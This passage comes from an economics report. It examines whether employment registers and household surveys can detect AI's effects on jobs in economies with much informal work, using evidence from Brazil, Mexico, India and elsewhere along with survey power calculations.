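The census also provides evidence on crowding, the risk that displaced workers drive down the earnings of people who already work informally. By 2000, informal earnings had fallen by about 4.3 per cent more in the harder-hit regions. By 2010, that difference was small and no longer statistically significant, although many more people were working informally and formal pay was still falling behind. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that people with lower incomes switched to cheaper goods from informal producers, which would have supported informal earnings, but they could not test this because they had no data on what people bought.

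### Where inspectors rarely came

Informal work can only absorb people if employers can get away with hiring them off the books. Ulyssea and Ponczek (2021), in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade*, tested how much this mattered after the Brazilian tariff cuts. Labour inspectors in Brazil travel by car from local offices, so they are less likely to visit firms far from one. Ulyssea and Ponczek phoned all 121 offices to find out when each had opened, and kept the 92 that existed before the cuts began. They compared how 411 regions changed between the 1991 and 2000 censuses, using the driving distance to the nearest office as a measure of how weakly the state enforced labour law.

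Here, the informality rate is the share of employees without a signed card, so it leaves out the self-employed. "Low-skilled" means that a worker had not finished high school. For a 10-point shock, the estimates for low-skilled workers are:

| | Close to a labour office | Far from a labour office |
|---|---|---|
| Informality rate among employees | +3 points | +10 points |
| Share of people without work | +3.9 points | about 0 |

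People lost their jobs in regions with strict enforcement, while those in regions with weak enforcement mostly kept working, but without a card. Self-employment also rose more where enforcement was weak. The wage estimates were too imprecise to show a difference.

Ulyssea and Ponczek also looked at RAIS, and found that registered employment fell more in regions with weak enforcement. Someone with only the register would have concluded that these regions were hit hardest, when their total employment held up best. Registered jobs fell more there partly because employers took some jobs off the books that they would have kept registered if inspectors had been nearby. Fewer registered firms also closed in these regions, probably because hiring informally cut their costs.

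Governments did not place labour offices at random, so regions far from one may also be poorer or more remote, for example, with less productive firms. The results hold when Ulyssea and Ponczek control for distance to the state capital, earlier informality, local government spending and inequality. They also argue that an unmeasured difference between the regions would be unlikely to raise informality and protect employment at the same time. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

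This result is a serious problem for comparisons between countries. If AI displaced the same share of office workers in two countries, the one with weaker enforcement could show a larger fall in registered employment but a smaller rise in unemployment. Neither figure alone would show which country's workers had lost more.

### Robots in three countries

Robots are a closer parallel to AI than tariff cuts are, because robots do some of the work themselves, while tariff cuts reduce demand for what local firms produce. *The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) covers Argentina, Brazil and Mexico from 2004 to 2016. Over that period, the number of industrial robots grew from almost none to about 2,000 in Argentina, from 200 to over 10,000 in Brazil, and from 2,500 to about 20,000 in Mexico.

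No source counts robots by district, so Brambilla and colleagues estimated each district's exposure from its mix of industries in the early 1990s and each industry's national number of robots per thousand workers. Firms may buy more robots when the local economy is doing well, which would hide job losses. To avoid this problem, the researchers used only the part of the increase in exposure that they could predict from robot use in the same industries in 22 European countries. They took their employment figures from household surveys of urban areas.

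In an average year, exposure grew by 0.027 robots per thousand workers. Compared with a district where it did not grow, this had the following estimated effects:

- Unemployment rose by 0.10 percentage points.
- The share of employees without pension contributions, their measure of informality, rose by 0.23 points.
- The number of formal employees fell by about 0.7 per cent.
- The numbers of informal employees and self-employed people appeared to rise, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change.

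Brambilla and colleagues conclude that informal work acted as a buffer. The rise in the informality rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the rate also rises when formal jobs disappear and nobody takes an informal one. In a district where 40 per cent of employees are informal, losing 0.7 per cent of formal jobs would by itself raise the rate by about 0.17 percentage points, roughly three quarters of the estimated effect. A separate test provides better evidence, as it found that informal employees increased as a share of the working-age population.

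The size of the effects is also hard to believe. The main estimate implies that one more robot adds 38 people to the unemployed. Brambilla and colleagues advise caution, and suggest that districts with more robots may also have adopted more software or outsourced more work. The effect on unemployment is small and statistically insignificant until they account for differences in local economic conditions. The fall in formal jobs is not significant under a stricter test that allows for other shocks shared by districts with similar industries. The effects on unemployment and informality remain significant under that test, so their direction is more reliable.

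National totals would not have revealed these effects. While robots were spreading, the average number of formal employees per district grew by 39 per cent in Brazil (to 2015) and by 16 per cent in Mexico. Brambilla and colleagues could detect an effect only because some districts gained fewer formal jobs than others. Their method, like those used in the Brazilian trade studies, compares places, so it cannot show how many jobs robots removed or created nationally.

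### Mexico in spring 2020

Mexico closed its schools on 23 March 2020 and suspended non-essential business in the same weeks. Its statistics office, INEGI, also had to stop home interviews, so it replaced its labour force survey with a telephone version. The March figure for people in work comes from the last ordinary survey. The April and June figures come from the telephone survey, as published in INEGI's *Encuesta Telefónica de Ocupación y Empleo (ETOE)* (2020) and *Resultados de la Encuesta Telefónica de Ocupación y Empleo (ETOE)* (2020) respectively. The register figures are from the social security institute, IMSS, as reported in the minimum wage commission's bulletin, CONASAMI's *Informe mensual del comportamiento de la economía* (2020).

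| 2020 | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured workers in the register (millions) | 20.48 | 19.93 | 19.58 | 19.50 |
| People in work (millions) | 55.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 48.3 |
| of whom in informal employment | 31.1 | 20.7 | 22.6 | 25.6 |
| Informality rate | 55.7% | 47.7% | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 2.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

The register lost 555,247 workers in April, or 2.7 per cent, the largest monthly fall since the series began in 1997, according to CONASAMI (2020). In the survey, the number of people in work fell by 12.5 million, more than twenty times as many. About 10.4 million of them had held informal jobs. A third of informal jobs disappeared within a month, compared with less than a tenth of formal jobs.

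Informal work in Mexico did not absorb the pandemic shock, at least at first. INEGI, the national statistics agency, attributes the loss in the informal sector to the closure of non-essential businesses. Street traders lose income when the streets are empty, and a dismissed clerk cannot start selling lunches to closed offices. The number of people working in very small businesses fell by 8.1 million, to 14.7 million.

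Some of the standard indicators were misleading. The informality rate fell by 8 percentage points, which in an ordinary year would look like great progress towards formalisation. Unemployment rose by only about 0.4 million people, because most of those who stopped working did not look for another job. INEGI found 20 million people who were not looking for work but would have taken it, up from 5.9 million in March. Part of that increase arose because INEGI reclassified into this group people who were temporarily away from an occupation but needed or wanted to work. Among those still in work, underemployment rose from 9.1 to 25.4 per cent, according to INEGI's *Principales resultados de la Encuesta Telefónica de Ocupación y Empleo (ETOE)* (2020).

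Average pay in the register was misleading too. In June it was 4.7 per cent higher than a year earlier after inflation, but CONASAMI attributes most of the rise to the loss of low-paid jobs.

Informal work also recovered first. Between April and June, it grew by 4.9 million people while the register lost another 428,000 workers. The register lost 1,113,677 jobs in total from March to June, according to Mexico News Daily's *Coronavirus erases 1 million formal jobs in first half of year*. The register alone suggested that employment was still falling in June, when 4.8 million people had just returned to work.

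It is much harder to say whether the recovery in informal work included people who had lost formal jobs. Most of it probably came from traders and informal employees returning to their old work as businesses reopened. CONEVAL (2020), then the public agency that measured poverty, followed the households that answered its telephone survey in both April and May. Of the people who left "labour poverty", meaning their household's earnings again covered a basic basket of food, 27.4 per cent had found work in the informal sector and 7.6 per cent in the formal sector. These figures do not show what kind of work those people had before.

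The survey figures are also much less certain than the register's. INEGI's April sample consisted of 14,294 homes whose telephone numbers it had from the ordinary survey, and fewer people responded than usual. INEGI called the results experimental and warned that they were not strictly comparable with earlier ones. It adjusted the sample to match first-quarter results, but that cannot fully correct for leaving out people without telephones, who may well have lost work at a different rate. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the labour force (people working or looking for work) runs from 9.1 to 14.9 million. For informal employment in June, it runs from 20.7 to 30.6 million, so the speed of the recovery is quite uncertain.

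Even the lowest of these estimates is far larger than anything in the register, and later evidence suggests that interviewing by telephone did not distort the results much. After interviewers resumed home visits, INEGI (2020) found no significant difference in the main indicators for July between the face-to-face interviews alone and the combined sample.

The survey and the register also differ on formal employment, which fell by about 2.1 million in April in the survey, nearly four times the loss in the register. Sampling error could account for some of this gap, and the survey also covers formal workers who are not insured with IMSS. Employers may also have sent people home without pay but kept them on the register, whereas INEGI counted workers as no longer employed if they had been suspended without pay or any guarantee of return. If employers who adopt AI cut hours or suspend staff before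 dismissing them, a register could also be late to show the effect.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Generative AI mainly affects office work and work done online, while tariff cuts and robots mainly affected factories, and lockdowns stopped work that brought people together. These earlier shocks are most useful for judging whether displaced workers can find informal work at all. On that question, Brazil's tariff cuts in the 1990s are a better guide than Mexico's lockdowns in 2020, because AI does not close streets or markets. A dismissed clerk can still sell lunches, as long as enough of her customers keep their jobs.

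Freelancers who translate or design for clients online are an exception. Many have no registered employer, and AI can do some of their work directly. Their informal work would shrink before formal work does, as street traders' work did in 2020, and neither registers nor benefit claims would show the loss.

The evidence is much less clear on whether informal work absorbs people with an office worker's education. Ulyssea and Ponczek found almost all the effects of the tariff cuts among people who had not finished high school. High school graduates did not move into informal employment in significant numbers, even where enforcement was weak, and their self-employment rose only slightly. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, who counted the self-employed as informal, found that the same tariff cuts had similar effects at all levels of education. In the robot study, people with secondary education moved into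 informal work, while unemployment rose among those with less schooling.

A billing clerk has typically finished secondary school, so these studies give conflicting predictions about her. They may conflict partly because that education used to be much rarer. In 1991, people who had finished high school made up only about 12 per cent of the population in the average Brazilian region, and they were probably better protected than a clerk with the same certificate is now. Brambilla and colleagues' result is more relevant because it covers a more recent period, but the people in their study were mostly competing with machines that weld and pack. They also found that workers under 36 were affected most, and those over 50 hardly at all. If AI affects workers in the same way, averages for the whole workforce will understate the effect on young people.

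Comparing occupations that AI can directly affect with occupations that it cannot can understate losses, because workers in the second group may be harmed indirectly. In the Brazilian register, workers in services and other industries that did not compete with imports still spent 5.7 fewer months in formal jobs if they lived in a harder-hit region, because customers had less money and there were fewer factory jobs to move to. Using them as an unaffected comparison group for factory workers would have produced an estimated loss of about 4 months instead of 10. Similarly, comparing clerks with shop assistants in one city would miss whatever the shop assistants lose when clerks spend less.

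These shocks also cannot settle whether AI will reduce employment, since AI also lowers firms' costs. They can show where and when to look for displacement if it occurs. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years. Five years after Brazil's last tariff cuts, the additional people without work still outnumbered the additional informal workers. If AI follows a similar course, displaced clerks surveyed now would be more likely to be without work than to be doing informal work such as selling lunches. Many of them might not count as unemployed because they have stopped looking for work.

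## AI's measured effects in registers and household surveys

Two studies have tried to measure AI's effect on employment in Brazil so far, using different official sources. De Souza's *AI in the Office and the Factory* (2025) uses the annual employment register, RAIS, and finds that AI increased registered employment overall but reduced it in office jobs. Duque's *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil* uses the household survey, PNAD Contínua, and finds that AI was followed by lower employment and pay among young people likely to do the kind of work it affects. The two results partly support each other, but neither study shows what happened to people who lost office jobs.

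### Registered software and registered jobs

In a working paper he revised in June 2026, De Souza, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, measures AI using a Brazilian government registry of software. Firms have been able to register their programs there since 1987 as proof of ownership. Each certificate gives the program's purpose, its programming languages and whether it uses AI, and an examiner checks the information. By 2016, 92 per cent of software firms more than two years old had registered at least one program. The number of firms owning registered AI software grew about fivefold between 2013 and 2024.

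Roughly equal shares of this software are for management and for production, and much of it is unrelated to office work. For example, an electricity company's program predicts power cuts and sends out repair crews, and another program spots defective units in a dog food factory.

To link software to jobs, de Souza compared the wording of each AI program's description with the labour ministry's descriptions of the tasks in 2,641 occupations. He then calculated a score for each occupation and year:

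AI exposure = sum over all AI programs registered so far of (similarity to the occupation's tasks) × (value of the program)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two AI programs exist. An invoicing program has a similarity of 0.4 to a billing clerk's tasks and a value of 5, and a weather program has a similarity of 0.05 and a value of 10. The clerk's exposure is then (0.4 × 5) + (0.05 × 10) = 2.5. De Souza estimated the values of 546 registrations from changes in their owners' share prices, and used those estimates to predict the values of the rest. His main results hardly change when every program counts equally.

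A high score means the software and the occupation involve similar tasks. It does not show whether the software replaces workers or helps them, so de Souza used RAIS to look at how employment changed from 2003 to 2024 as exposure grew. He left out IT workers, government employees and the military.

Simply comparing occupations with more and less AI could mislead, because developers may write AI for occupations that are already growing or shrinking. De Souza therefore needed a factor that brought more AI to some occupations but was unrelated to the Brazilian labour market. He used the growth of online help for AI programmers, measured by posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and on programming mailing lists. More help for a programming language makes it cheaper to write AI software in that language.

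This affects occupations differently because programming languages have specialities. Banks rely heavily on COBOL, an old language with few AI resources, while R, a language for statistics, has many. AI therefore became cheaper to develop for archivists, whose tasks overlap with statistical analysis, than for bank tellers. For each occupation and year, de Souza calculated:

Ease of development = sum over languages of (occupation's similarity to software written in that language before 2003) × (language's share of that year's AI posts)

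He added up these values from 2003 onwards and used the totals as an instrument, meaning that he estimated the effect on employment using only the part of AI exposure that the totals predict. This works only if the instrument affects employment solely through AI. De Souza cannot prove this, but several checks support it. The instrument does not predict changes in employment between 1995 and 2010, before most of the AI software existed. It is also unrelated to import prices and to the spread of other technologies. Posts in Russian and Japanese, which few Brazilian programmers read, do not predict AI development in Brazil.

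### More production jobs, fewer office jobs

When an occupation's AI exposure rose by one standard deviation, its registered employment rose 2.2 per cent. Hires and separations both increased, but hires increased more. The gains went mainly to people aged 20 to 39 and to those who had not finished high school. Average pay did not change significantly, which de Souza attributes to the arrival of lower-paid workers. He estimates pay rose 0.8 per cent after accounting for workers' characteristics.

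The direction of the employment result is fairly robust, but its size ranges from 0.8 per cent with a simpler instrument to 4.5 per cent with fewer controls. Without any instrument, the effect is close to zero. De Souza attributes this to developers in Brazil tending to write AI for occupations that are already in decline. The finding of job gains therefore depends on whether the instrument is valid.

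The average also combines a rise in employment in production occupations, including farming and manufacturing, with a fall in administrative ones. Both changes are about 5 per cent in the paper's introduction, but its detailed results show a rise of 3.4 per cent and a fall of 2.6 per cent. Employment of managers and highly skilled professionals hardly changed.

The billing clerk from the earlier example belongs to the group that lost jobs. Employment did worst in occupations that involve data entry, filling in forms or tax compliance, where the effect of AI was 3 to 8 percentage points more negative than in occupations without such tasks. Young workers were hit hardest. De Souza argues that AI replaces people who record and organise information, while it helps people who use information to decide what to do next. A machine operator whose software warns of breakdowns needs less experience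 to do the job well, so employers can hire younger and less educated operators.

De Souza also concludes that AI increased total employment in Brazil, which is harder to establish. His main estimate compares occupations within the same broad group in the same year. If AI removed the same share of jobs from every administrative occupation, this comparison would show no effect. The estimate rises to 3.4 per cent when he also compares occupations across groups, so the gain does not come from the grouping. But both versions compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so they could show a gain without any rise in total employment if factories hired their new machine operators from other registered jobs.

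The study also contains little evidence about generative AI, which writes text and answers questions, because about 99 per cent of the registered AI software makes predictions instead. When de Souza estimated the effects of the two kinds separately, generative AI reduced employment by about 1.6 per cent per standard deviation of exposure, and the positive estimate for predictive AI was no longer statistically significant. He points out that 81 per cent of the generative software is for management, where AI tends to replace data processing.

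A clerk's employer might also use ChatGPT, which is American software and would not normally be in the Brazilian registry. De Souza argues that foreign software matters little in Brazil, since imports of computer services were only 9.3 per cent of the industry's value added in 2015, but that figure predates ChatGPT by seven years. He controls for exposure to AI patents in the United States, but patents do not show which Brazilian offices use a chatbot.

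### What the register could not show

The public version of RAIS has no codes that identify individuals, so de Souza could count the jobs in each occupation but could not track workers who left them. He had a version with such codes, but only up to 2016. His estimate of the effect on employment becomes statistically significant only when the data include years after 2017, so that version ends too early to show where displaced workers went. He says that what happens to displaced administrative workers is an open question.

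He also does not establish where the new production workers came from, but suggests that AI may have drawn people of high-school age into work. Many of these workers may also have already been working informally on farms or in workshops before employers registered them. This would raise registered employment without creating the same number of new jobs, as happened with Mexico's app drivers in July 2025.

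The paper includes one test of informality. De Souza used labour inspection records from 2004 to 2016 to check whether inspectors found more informal employment in occupations where AI had become easier to develop. They did not, and he takes this as a sign that AI was not changing the share of informal workers across occupations.

This is weak evidence about displaced workers, because the records stop before AI has a detectable effect on employment in his data. Inspectors also record violations only in the firms they visit, so a former clerk who sells lunches from home would not appear. The test is better at its main purpose, ruling out changes in labour inspection as an explanation for the employment results. A household survey would allow a more direct test of informality.

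### Young people in the household survey

Duque's article, published by the Brazilian research institute FGV IBRE, uses PNAD Contínua data from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. His main problem was deciding who was exposed to AI. If he used people's current occupations, a clerk who had lost her job and become a cook would count as barely exposed.

Duque avoided this by predicting exposure from personal characteristics. He used the survey from the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release, and an ILO index of which occupations generative AI could affect. From these he estimated how likely people were to work in a highly exposed occupation, given their age, sex, education, race, state and whether they lived in a city. People with the same characteristics have the same predicted exposure in every quarter of the study.

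The prediction groups people with similar chances of doing exposed work. Two women with the same characteristics, such as 24-year-olds with high school certificates in urban São Paulo, get the same score even if one is a billing clerk and the other is a cook or out of work. This is imprecise, but unlike the register, the comparison includes people who would have become clerks if a firm had hired them.

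Duque then compared people with higher and lower predicted exposure in each quarter, separately for three age groups. Among those aged 18 to 29, the more exposed became less likely to have a job relative to the less exposed, and the gap widened through 2024 and 2025. Their relative pay also fell. Among people aged 30 to 44 and 45 to 59, the effects on employment stayed close to zero, although pay showed some sign of falling in the most recent quarters. The article presents the effects only in charts and does not convert them into a number of jobs.

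A summary above Duque's article describes generative AI as affecting 30 million workers in Brazil. That figure counts people whose occupations had some exposure to it in the third quarter of 2025, or 29.6 per cent of all workers. Duque explains that exposure is only a potential effect, and that his estimates are differences between groups, not total effects.

### How firm the survey result is

Because exposure depends on characteristics such as age and education, other changes that affected the same people could look like effects of AI. Duque controls for anything that affected everyone in the urban or rural part of a state in a given quarter. He also controls for education, but assumes its effect on employment stayed the same throughout. If high interest rates led employers to hire fewer educated young people, for instance, he could attribute part of that fall to AI.

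A more serious weakness is that the data include only three full quarters before ChatGPT. Duque used these to estimate whether exposed people's employment was already rising or falling relative to others', and then removed that trend from the later results:

Adjusted effect = estimated effect − (number of quarters since the base quarter) × (earlier trend per quarter)

Any error in the trend accumulates over time. The data end 11 quarters after the third quarter of 2022, so if that quarter is the base, a trend that is wrong by 0.1 percentage points a quarter makes the final estimate wrong by 1.1 points.

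Three quarters are also too few to separate a trend from normal seasonal changes. Young Brazilians' unemployment is normally high early in the year. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell from 14.9 to 12.0 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to Lameiras, Corseuil and Lima (2026), in *Desempenho recente do mercado de trabalho*, a review by the government research institute IPEA. Seasonal changes that affect all young people equally do not matter for Duque's comparison. But if exposed young people's employment usually rises faster than others' between the first and third quarters, his adjustment would treat this as a lasting trend and subtract more of it every quarter. This would create a growing shortfall even if AI had no effect. Data from before 2022 would help to check this, though the pandemic makes some of those years hard to use.

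Duque's result concerns only the difference between groups, so it could hold even in a good job market for young people. MTE, the labour ministry, counted 2.7 million unemployed people aged 18 to 24 in the first quarter of 2026, among the lowest numbers since 2012. Low unemployment does not contradict his result either, because the unemployment rate fell while employment was also falling. Over the year to that quarter, employment in this age group fell by 1.1 per cent, but the number working or looking for work fell faster, by 2.3 per cent. Lameiras and colleagues suggest that part of the longer decline in young people's participation may come from social programmes that keep them in school.

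Duque does not split his results by formality, so his study cannot show whether displaced workers moved into informal work. A clerk who loses her job and starts selling lunches still counts as employed, so her loss would appear only as lower earnings. The fall in young people's pay could therefore reflect lower wages in the same jobs, moves into informal work, or both. The survey records whether jobs are formal, so he or others could repeat the analysis separately for formal and informal work.

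### Where the two studies agree

Both studies suggest that AI has reduced employment among young people who do office work or would otherwise have done it. The agreement is indirect, because de Souza tracks occupations rather than individuals, and Duque compares people by their characteristics rather than by whether they worked in an office. But the two methods have quite different weaknesses, so an error in Duque's trend, for example, would not affect de Souza's results.

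| | De Souza | Duque |
|---|---|---|
| Source | RAIS, the annual register | PNAD Contínua, the household survey |
| Period | 2003–2024 | Early 2022 to mid-2025 |
| Who is included | Registered workers, except IT and government staff | People aged 18 to 59, with or without work |
| Kind of AI | Brazilian software, 99% of it predictive | Generative AI |
| Exposure | Similarity between software and an occupation's tasks | Likelihood of doing exposed work, given personal characteristics |
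| Main result | More production jobs, fewer office jobs | Lower relative employment and pay at ages 18–29 |
| Formal and informal work | Formal only, plus a test using inspection records | Both, without a split |

De Souza finds job gains among workers aged 20 to 39, while Duque finds losses among people aged 18 to 29. Both may be right, because the gains and losses may have fallen on different groups of young people. De Souza's gains were concentrated among workers without a high school certificate, and the most exposed people in Duque's study tend to be better educated. A factory could have hired more young machine operators in the same years that offices hired fewer young clerks.

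The choice of exposure measure also explains part of the difference. When de Souza replaced his own measure with widely used exposure scores, the estimated effect on registered employment became generally negative. The workers and years were the same, so the change cannot have come from using a register instead of a survey. He attributes the change to the scores giving more weight to AI in offices and less to AI in production. Duque's ILO index was not among the scores he listed, but it also measures potential exposure from the tasks in each occupation.

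The two studies' estimates are not comparable, even where they have the same sign. De Souza estimates the percentage change in an occupation's registered jobs, while Duque estimates the change in a person's chance of having any work. The number of registered jobs falls by one if a billing clerk leaves registered work to sell lunches informally, and rises by one if an employer registers a farmhand who used to work off the books. Duque's employment count stays the same in both cases. Subtracting one estimate from the other would therefore not give the number of people who moved into informal work.

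In a dissertation at the Federal University of Paraná, *Efeitos da inteligência artificial sobre a renda e o emprego no Brasil*, Lopes (2026) uses Brazilian patents and occupation descriptions to measure exposure to AI between 2010 and 2024. Lopes finds that AI's negative effects in the formal labour market were relatively stronger for women. The results cover formal work, so they cannot show whether women also moved into informal jobs more often than men did.

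### A quarter when the two sources disagreed

Brazil's monthly register and household survey can move in opposite directions even when no one is trying to measure AI's effects. Lameiras and colleagues compared the two sources for the first quarter of 2026. The table shows changes from the same quarter of 2025, and its first two columns of figures both measure employees with signed work cards.

| Sector | Signed card, Novo Caged | Signed card, PNAD Contínua | No signed card, PNAD Contínua | Self-employed, PNAD Contínua |
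|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT, finance and business services | +4.4% | −0.7% | +9.2% | +9.5% |
| Transport | +3.8% | −1.3% | +11.2% | +5.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | +4.6% | −3.4% | +1.2% | +2.8% |
| Health and education | +1.7% | +3.7% | +11.5% | +3.4% |
| All sectors | +2.5% | +1.1% | +1.3% | +2.4% |

The first row contains many of the office jobs that generative AI could affect. In the register, the sector added jobs faster than the economy as a whole, but in the survey, jobs with signed cards fell slightly while other kinds of work grew rapidly. Someone with only the survey might conclude that firms were displacing their staff into informal work or hiring them back as contractors. Total employment in the sector grew by 3.2 per cent in the survey, or about 405,000 people.

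IPEA attributes the gap to differences in how the two sources collect data and in how seasonal job losses affect them. This may well be part of the answer, but comparing the same quarter in two years should remove any seasonal pattern that repeats. Sampling error (see the next section) could account for some of the gap. The survey shows registered employment in mining rising by 21.8 per cent and self-employment there falling by 61.0 per cent, which suggests that its figures for small groups are very noisy.

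The register and the survey may also place the same worker in different sectors. If an agency employs a cleaner and sends her to a hospital, the register counts her under the agency's industry, but she might tell an interviewer that she works in health. This would fit the results for health and education, where registered jobs grew faster in the survey than in the register. It would less easily explain the differences in transport or restaurants.

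A more detailed breakdown of the register shows weaker job growth in some kinds of office work. In the year to April 2026, registered jobs grew by 2.3 per cent overall, but by only 1.7 per cent in information and communication and 0.5 per cent in finance. Growth was faster in administrative services (3.1 per cent), a category that includes security and cleaning contractors, and in professional and technical services (4.9 per cent). Figures for a broad sector can therefore hide weak hiring in part of it, though these figures do not show that AI slowed hiring in finance.

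The survey interviews the same people more than once, so it also tracks moves into and out of formal jobs. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, formal employment fell by about 0.7 per cent in the survey but rose by 1.2 per cent in the register. More people moved into formal jobs from other kinds of work than moved the other way, which added 0.30 percentage points to formal employment. Moves between formal jobs and having no work subtracted 0.89 points, as they do to some extent in most quarters. Nationally, formal workers do not appear to have moved into informal jobs in large numbers. A similar calculation for young office workers would be a more useful test of AI's effects, although it would rest on far fewer people.

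### Evidence from India and other countries

India's main household survey of work, the Periodic Labour Force Survey, covers formal and informal jobs. Researchers have used it mostly to find out who is exposed to AI, but exposure does not show whether anyone has lost work. *India's Jobs in Transition*, a report from ICPP, a research centre at Ashoka University, uses seven rounds of the survey to track jobs and wages between 2018 and 2025, and links occupations to two exposure indices. The report treats growth in self-employment with caution, because people may start a low-productivity business when they cannot find anything better. Employment and wages rising together are a stronger sign that employers want more workers.

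*The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) covers 83,000 employed graduates in the 2025 survey. Graduates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, official categories for historically disadvantaged groups, were 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations less exposed to generative AI than upper-caste graduates in the same district. One reason is that a quarter of the Scheduled Caste graduates and a third of the Scheduled Tribe graduates worked in farming or elementary jobs. AI could still harm graduates with low exposure scores. If offices hire fewer beginners, some of these graduates lose a chance to leave farm work, but a score based on their present occupation does not measure that loss.

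Studies of AI's actual effects in India look mainly at companies. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* compares Indian IT services firms before and after 2022. In the raw figures, annual net hiring fell from 8.3 to 3.1 per cent of staff in the more exposed firms, but stayed near 7.7 per cent in less exposed engineering firms. The difference is small and imprecise in the full statistical analysis, and is larger and statistically significant only in a subset of firms with better data. ICRIER's *AI and Jobs*, based on a survey of 651 IT firms, also finds slower entry-level hiring but no large-scale job losses.

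These results resemble the losses among young office workers in Brazil, but they concern an industry that employs a small and unusually well-educated part of India's workforce. The firms' figures cannot show what happened to graduates they did not hire. Some may have found other registered jobs, and others may have started freelancing or stayed in education.

Published studies that measure AI's effect on employment with registers or household surveys are hard to find for Mexico, the Philippines, Colombia and South Africa. Mexico, at least, has the data for such a study, with a monthly social security register and a regular labour force survey. A study like Duque's would need data from a long period before ChatGPT's release, and anyone using the register would have to exclude the platform workers who joined it in 2025.

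### The case for registers

Registers are arguably still the best place to look for AI's effects, even in countries with a lot of informal work, because generative AI can do much of what office workers do, and office jobs are more often registered than street trading or farm work. In a review of evidence from Latin America, Montes-Rojas and colleagues report that formal workers are much more exposed than informal ones, both to automation and to AI that assists them. Exposure is also higher among women, young people and the better educated. If displacement starts in registered offices, it should appear early in registers.

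Registers are also detailed enough to show effects in narrow occupations. With RAIS, de Souza could compare thousands of them and found that data-entry work did worse than other office work. A national total, or even a figure for all clerical jobs, could have hidden this. The register also records hires and separations, so researchers can check whether employment is falling because firms are dismissing people or hiring fewer.

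American studies using payroll records and household survey data have reached different results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The study found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. An earlier review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), puts the fall at 13 per cent. Chandar used the main American household survey and found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. The results may differ because payroll records contain enough young workers in each occupation to reveal a change that a survey would miss. They may also differ because Chandar compared whole occupations, and including older workers can obscure losses among the young.

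Registers may detect displacement first, but they cannot measure how much harm it does because they do not show whether former clerks are out of work, selling lunches or working as contractors.

Many people whose work AI can affect do not appear in an employment register. In Brazil, the informality rate in the first quarter of 2026 was 37.3 per cent overall and 20.8 per cent among people with a degree, according to Lameiras and colleagues. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes labour force surveys and administrative data as representative of the entire labour market, which is reasonable for the surveys but not for employment registers in most developing economies.

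Registers are therefore useful for finding out which formal occupations are losing jobs and when, but much less useful for estimating how many people AI has left worse off. Linking them to household surveys could help. If Brazil's statisticians matched people in the household survey to their records in RAIS, researchers could identify clerks who had lost registered jobs and see from their interviews whether they were working, in what kind of job and for how much. The match would cover only people in the survey's sample, so it might include few displaced clerks.

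## How accurately household surveys can detect AI's effects

A labour force survey that reaches 50,000 workers would include about 1,000 people from an occupation that employs 2 per cent of the workforce. If AI removed a tenth of the jobs in that occupation between two quarters, a typical survey of this size would miss the loss about two times in three. Sampling error limits how small a change any household survey can detect, and surveys' other errors tend to be largest for the kinds of work that displaced people are likely to take up.

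### The smallest change a survey can detect

Chance decides which households end up in a sample, so two quarters' estimates will differ slightly even if nothing has changed. The minimum detectable change (MDC) is the smallest true change that a survey would usually find statistically significant. "Usually" here means 80 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. For an occupation's share of all workers, the formula is:

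MDC = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[2 × D × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − R × r)]

Here p is the occupation's share of workers and n is the number of workers in each quarter's sample. R is the share of the sample that interviewers visit in both quarters, and r is the correlation between the same people's answers in the two quarters. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from requiring 80 per cent power. The root contains a 2 because both quarters have sampling error.

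D is the design effect, the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample divided by the variance from a purely random sample of the same size. Statistical offices usually cluster their samples to save on travel, choosing small areas first and then several homes in each. South Africa's survey does this with a master sample of about 33,000 dwellings, according to documentation from DataFirst. Neighbours often do similar work, so a second interview in the same area adds less information than one somewhere else. If D is 2, 50,000 interviews give only as precise an estimate as 25,000 random ones.

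With p = 0.02, n = 50,000, D = 2 and no overlap between the quarters, the square root is 0.00125 and the MDC is 0.0035, or 0.35 percentage points. In the invented country of 10 million workers, the number of clerks would have to fall from 200,000 by 35,000, or 17.5 per cent, before the survey could be expected to detect the change. For clerks under 30, who make up 0.5 per cent of workers in this example, the fall would have to be about 35 per cent.

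Interviewing the same households in both quarters makes smaller changes detectable, because people who were clerks both times add no random difference between the two estimates. If 80 per cent of the sample is the same and answers correlate at 0.7, the variance of the estimated change is multiplied by 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44. The minimum detectable change (MDC) is multiplied by the square root of that, 0.66, and falls from 17.5 to about 12 per cent.

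This gain mostly disappears when researchers compare the same quarter of two consecutive years, as they often do to avoid seasonal patterns. In Brazil's survey, the overlap in dwellings then drops from 80 to 20 per cent, according to IBGE. The table uses these overlap rates for the invented survey, with an assumed correlation of 0.7 between answers however far apart the interviews are.

| Comparison | Detectable fall, whole occupation | Detectable fall, under-30s |
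|---|---|---|
| Two quarters with separate samples | 17.5% | 35% |
| Consecutive quarters, 80% overlap | 12% | 23% |
| Same quarter a year apart, 20% overlap | 16% | 33% |
| Averages of two consecutive years | 11% | 23% |

Many European countries and Türkiye interview each household for two quarters, skip two, and then interview it for two more, so 50 per cent of the sample overlaps both from quarter to quarter and from year to year. In the invented survey, the MDC would be 14 per cent for either comparison. This pattern suits research on AI slightly better than Brazil's when researchers compare single quarters a year apart.

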